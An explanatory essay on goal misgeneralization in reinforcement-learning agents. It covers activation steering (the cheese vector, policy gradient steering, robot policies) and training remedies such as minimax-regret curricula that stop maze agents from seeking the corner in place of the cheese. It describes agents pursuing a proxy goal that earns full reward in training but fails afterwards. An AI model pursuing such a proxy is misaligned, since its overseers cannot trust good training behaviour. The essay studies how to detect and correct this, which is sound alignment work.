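The maze was an unusually easy case. The two images used to compute the cheese vector differ only in the cheese, whereas a prompt that invites kindness differs in many ways from one that invites unkindness. The cheese vector also worked best in the maze that produced it, and it often fails in another maze unless the cheese is in nearly the same place. A vector for a language model has to work on new text, which is closer to using the cheese vector in another maze.

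### A choice between two routes

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) use a gridworld experiment to show how the choice of contrast can make a steering vector useless. They trained a small network to move from a start square to a goal, which it could reach by an upper or a lower route. Without steering, it took the upper route with probability 0.43. They then tried to make it take one route more often without changing its weights.

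Of the methods compared, contrastive activation addition is the most similar to the cheese vector. It takes the average activations over runs on the preferred route and subtracts the average over runs on the other route. K-Steer follows the gradient of a classifier trained on activations, and COAST reshapes the activations to resemble those from the preferred runs. All three methods used successful runs of the unsteered policy as examples.

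| Method | Upper route, when steered up | Lower route, when steered down |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The contrastive vector did no better than a random one because the network has no memory. At the fork, it receives the same image and has the same activations $h$ whichever way the agent then goes, so the difference there is $h-h=0$. Averaging over whole runs does give a nonzero vector, but it comes from squares that the agent reaches after it has already chosen.

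Policy gradient steering, the method that Poupart and colleagues propose, uses the actions as well as the activations. It averages

$$v=\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t-b)\,\nabla_h\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\big]$$

over a few runs, where $G_t$ is a score for what followed the action $a_t$, $b$ is a baseline and $o_t$ is the observation. The gradient is the change in activations that would make the action more likely. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations therefore favours actions that led to high scores.

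A simplified case shows why this works at the fork. Suppose the network can only go up or down, and its preference for each action is the product of $h$ with a weight vector, $w_{\text{up}}$ or $w_{\text{down}}$. If it goes up with probability $p$, the gradient is $(1-p)(w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{down}})$ for going up and $-p(w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{down}})$ for going down. Scoring one run of each as +1 and −1 and taking the average gives

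$$v=\tfrac12\,(w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{down}}).$$

This points towards going up even though $h$ was the same in both runs. In the real gridworld, one example of each route was also enough to raise the probability of the upper route to 0.82.

The result is consistent with the cheese vector's success. The maze network also lacks memory, but the cheese vector comes from comparing two different pictures, with and without cheese, so the activations differ before the mouse moves. A vector made by subtracting the activations in runs that reached the corner from those in runs that reached the cheese would have the gridworld's problem, because both would be identical at the decision square. A fairer gridworld counterpart to the cheese vector would compare the original picture with one in which the lower route is blocked. Poupart and colleagues don't include such a comparison.

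They also tested whether vectors combine, using a chess network and three tactics (forks, pins and skewers). A vector for one tactic made the correct move in that tactic's puzzles about 1.5 times as probable on average, and all three vectors together made it about 2.2 times as probable.

This result seems to give some support to Turner's hope of combining many vectors, but the three may largely push in the same direction. Each vector alone changed the policy by about 0.1, as measured by KL divergence, and the three together changed it by 0.69. By a rough calculation, three unrelated changes of this size would add up to 0.3 and three identical ones to 0.9. The vectors probably share a general tendency towards tactical moves, so the test provides little evidence about combining edits with unrelated aims.

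### Steering robots

Several papers from 2026 apply similar edits to large models that control robots. Lei and colleagues recorded a robot policy's activations during successful and failed attempts at a task, trained linear classifiers to distinguish the two, and used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors. On 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar scenes or layouts, the average success rate rose from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent.

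Lei and colleagues chose tasks where the policy already succeeded about 10 to 85 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't extend to tasks it can't do at all. They also chose the strength and sign of the edit separately for each task. On some tasks, adding the vectors worked better than subtracting them, even though the vectors point towards failure and subtracting them should always help. They suggest that the vector represents some quantity that a task can have too much or too little of. If so, a classifier could predict failure well without showing which way to steer.

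A fixed vector also has the same strength throughout an attempt. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead steers a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, and only when its recent history looks more like past failures than past successes. With 24 recorded attempts per task, success rose by about 10 per cent relative to the unsteered models. Lei and colleagues used different tasks, so the two gains don't show which method is better.

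Zhou and colleagues vary the strength of the edit but keep its direction fixed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which the best direction can depend on the robot's current state, because the same change in action has different effects in different places. The cheese vector has a similar limitation because it is computed only at the mouse's starting square.

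These robot papers and the gridworld study all cite the 2023 paper by Turner and colleagues on language models as a source of the technique. Poupart and colleagues don't cite the maze study. The robot experiments also address a different kind of failure, since they are meant to make a policy succeed more often at its intended task rather than redirect one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

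## Reducing the corner bias through the choice of training mazes

Activation edits work on a network that has already learned to favour the corner. A designer can also try to prevent the bias by choosing training mazes in which going to the corner earns clearly less reward than going to the cheese.

### Widening the region where cheese appears

Langosco and colleagues varied the corner region from 1 to 16 squares a side and tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions got the cheese more often, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was "quite large". This somewhat surprised the researchers, because these agents had been trained on mazes where the cheese was not always exactly in the corner.

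Part of the improvement comes from the test itself, because a larger training region makes more of the test mazes resemble the training mazes. In a 25 by 25 maze, a region 5 squares a side covers 4 per cent of the board, and one 16 squares a side covers 41 per cent. A fairer test would count only mazes with the cheese outside each agent's training region. In the regressions by Mini and colleagues, the cheese's distance from the corner still mattered with a region 15 squares a side.

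Widening the region also rules out only some proxies, because a mouse that went to the cheese when it was inside the region and to the corner when it wasn't would still earn full reward in training.

### Moving the coin in a few levels

In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end ran there and often skipped a coin placed elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, agents made this mistake much less often, and a larger share reduced it further.

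An agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the visible coin less often than that, so they weren't ignoring it completely.

Counting coins tests the actor but not the critic. In the agent trained with the coin at the end, the critic's estimate of future reward was highest at the end wall, and seeing a coin did not discernibly change it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot the critic rated highest. The actor and critic had learned different proxies, so better behaviour after training with randomly placed coins wouldn't show that both had improved.

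### Mazes that distinguish the corner from the cheese

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, gives a theory of when such exceptions are too rare to help. For a maze $\theta$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $R$, the expected return is the average discounted reward:

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R_t\Big]$$

The expected regret is how far this falls short of the best possible return in the same maze:

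$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

If the reward for cheese is 1 and we ignore discounting, a mouse that never gets to reachable cheese has a regret of 1. If walls block every route to the cheese, the regret is 0, because no policy could have done better.

Let $R$ be the true goal, reaching the cheese, and $\tilde R$ the proxy goal, reaching the corner. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ is also optimal for $R$. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing because the shortest route to one is the shortest route to the other. A maze is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ gets a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are $C$-distinguishing, since a mouse can go to the corner and stay there. The definition requires only one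 such policy because another mouse might visit the corner and then fetch the cheese.

### The two theorems

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that $C$-distinguishing mazes make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. Let $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ and $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the averages over a distribution of mazes $\Lambda$. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theorems apply to any policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it.

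The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximizes average return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\rm train})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\rm train})-\varepsilon$$

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\rm deploy})\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\rm deploy})-\beta C.$$

The policy is good enough to pass in training but pursues the proxy afterwards. The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy. Its loss is zero in non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

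The second theorem replaces average return with minimax regret, which judges a policy by its regret on the distribution of mazes that is worst for it. If

$$\max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\ \le\ \min_{\pi'}\max_\Lambda G^R(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon,$$

then

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\rm deploy})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\rm deploy})-\varepsilon.$$

A policy that sees the whole maze can be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within the tolerance therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, including the deployment distribution.

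For example, suppose 1 in 10,000 training mazes is distinguishing and the tolerance is 1 per cent, so $\alpha=0.0001$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.0001 of average return in training, which is well within the tolerance. If 90 per cent of deployment mazes are distinguishing and the mouse gets nothing in them, it loses 0.9 of average return in deployment. Minimax regret excludes this mouse because its regret in a single distinguishing maze is 1, which is far above the tolerance. A mouse whose maximum regret is within the tolerance could miss reachable cheese at most 1 per cent of the time in any maze, however rare that maze was in training.

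The first theorem shows that a corner-seeking policy can pass, but not that training will find one. Relying on average return can still be unsafe when $\alpha$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. If 2 per cent of mazes were distinguishing, a mouse that ignored the cheese in half of those mazes would still be within a tolerance of 1 per cent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training agents on the mazes with the lowest return instead of those with the highest regret, but the agents failed even in ordinary mazes. For most training mixtures, about 80 per cent of the mazes selected were unsolvable. Such mazes always give the lowest return, but they have no regret and the agent learns nothing from them.

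### Testing the theory with cheese in the corner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a simplified game called Cheese in the Corner, where the corner is the top left. The maze is 13 by 13, and each square has a 25 per cent chance of being a wall, so there can be loops. Each training maze had the cheese in the corner with probability $1-\alpha$ and on a random open square with probability $\alpha$. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 10 per cent and also tried 0 and 100 per cent. They used a network similar to Langosco and colleagues' and trained it with the same algorithm, PPO, for 200 million steps.

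They compared three ways of choosing mazes:

- Domain randomization, the standard method, draws new mazes from the fixed mixture.
- Prioritized level replay also draws from the mixture, but stores the 4,096 mazes with the highest estimated regret and updates the policy only on those.
- ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to stored mazes. In the main experiments, the edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's start, but not the cheese.

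The last two methods need an estimate of regret. One estimate compares the agent's current return with the best return from any earlier attempt at that maze. The other computes the best possible return exactly from the shortest path, which is feasible in a small maze but usually not in a realistic task.

Domain randomization produced corner-seeking agents until about 10 per cent of mazes were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods avoided this at 1 per cent, and some did at lower shares, including ACCEL with exact regret at 0.001 per cent. The agents that failed had misgeneralized, since they still did well when the cheese was in the corner and reached the corner when it was elsewhere.

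If each of the 256 parallel games got a new maze every 128 steps, an agent saw about 1.56 million mazes. At 1 per cent, about 15,600 of them came from the random-cheese generator, which was too few for domain randomization to work. The threshold varies between tasks. In CoinRun, 2 per cent helped greatly, and in another maze game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, domain randomization worked from about 1 per cent.

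Longer training helped only a little in the game with the dish. When 0.1 per cent of the mazes were distinguishing mazes, policies trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, 1,500 million steps of domain randomization were still less effective than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

### Where regret-based training failed

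The theorem guarantees robustness to any change in the mix of mazes, but in practice the methods failed when distinguishing mazes were too rare to find. When training included no distinguishing mazes, replay had none to store. ACCEL succeeded in that case only when the researchers let its edits move the cheese, which gave it another source of distinguishing mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's start fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Some regret-trained agents that did well on average still failed at particular positions.

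Bad estimates of regret caused a different failure in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Chests were plentiful in ordinary training levels but scarce in the distinguishing ones, so agents seldom achieved a high return in the distinguishing levels by chance. The best return so far was therefore far below what was possible, which made the estimated regret too low. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization, probably because its edits made it rely more on the misleading estimates.

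The theory and the experiments both assume that the designer can generate distinguishing mazes and that the reward in them is correct. The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy is or which mazes are distinguishing, because high regret identifies those mazes. These assumptions are easy to meet in a maze game, but in a real task, nobody may have thought to simulate the unusual situations that would reveal a proxy, or the reward function may be wrong in them. If the reward is wrong, training more on those situations could teach the agent the error.

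### Corner first, cheese later

Agents may learn to go to the corner even when many training mazes have cheese elsewhere. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a similar network on an 11 by 11 grid without inner walls. In their main example, the cheese was on a random square in 60 per cent of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random. It then went to the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. Each change was fairly sudden.

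This supports the guess, made about the original maze network, that the network learns corner-seeking first. It also means that an agent can be corner-seeking because its training stopped too early. Elliott and colleagues explain the order with the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity based on how regret changes when the network's parameters vary slightly. Across 25 networks, the coefficient averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases.

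In the idealized form of learning they analyse, a simple policy gives way to a more complex one with less regret after about $n$ episodes, where

$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\text{difference in complexity}}{\text{difference in regret}}.$$

Complexity rises by about 203 from the corner phase to the cheese phase. If the difference in regret were 0.01, the policy would switch phases after roughly 250,000 episodes. The two policies do equally well when the cheese is in the corner, so halving the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese halves the difference in regret and delays the switch to about 530,000 episodes. Nobody has proved that ordinary training follows this formula, and these numbers only illustrate why rarer exceptions should take longer to affect the policy.

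### Retraining compared with editing

| | Changing the training mazes | Editing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A generator that can put cheese elsewhere, and a correct reward there | Access to the activations, and either a channel and target square or a matching image without cheese |
| Cost | In Cheese in the Corner, about 40 minutes on one GPU with domain randomization, or 80 with regret-based methods | One or two extra forward passes for a vector and a small change on every later pass, besides the work of finding the edit |
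| Effect on the network | Different weights | Same weights, so the old behaviour returns when the edit stops |
| Result | The agent usually goes to the cheese if there are enough distinguishing mazes | The mouse often goes to a chosen square or ignores the cheese |

The last row matters most for removing the corner bias. The edits that Mini and colleagues tried don't make the mouse reliably prefer the cheese. Adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector each did almost nothing, and zeroing channel 121 helped in mazes chosen to favour that edit. An operator could clamp channel 55 at the cheese's real position, but would have to locate the cheese in every maze, which the network already does.

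Edits do have an advantage when retraining is impossible or no trustworthy reward is available. They are also easy to undo and can show what a channel does. Retraining can correct the behaviour without anyone understanding the network, but then the only evidence that the bias is gone is good behaviour in the tested mazes.

That evidence may not fully apply to retraining a finished network instead of training a new one from scratch. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape and then, in a second stage, another. In tests with two objects, the agents still favoured colours and shapes from the first stage, even those that weren't part of the second goal. The second stage contained only the new goal object, so agents never lost reward by pursuing the old one. A corner-seeking mouse retrained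 on distinguishing mazes would lose reward by going to the corner, which might weaken the old tendency more.

Nobody has reported searching the internals of agents trained on deliberately mixed mazes or with regret-based methods for cheese-tracking channels or a pull toward the corner. For the networks trained with wider corner regions, the evidence about internals comes mostly from Turner's test of the cheese vector. Brown and Young studied behaviour, and Elliott and colleagues measured the complexity of whole networks and left a layer-by-layer analysis for later.

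A simple first test would be to compute the top-right vector for an agent that reliably goes to the cheese, using mazes with padding around them, and add it to later forward passes. If the mouse then left the cheese for the corner, the network would still contain something that can produce the old behaviour. If the mouse's behaviour didn't change, that would be weaker evidence that the tendency was gone, because the retrained network might represent it in another layer.
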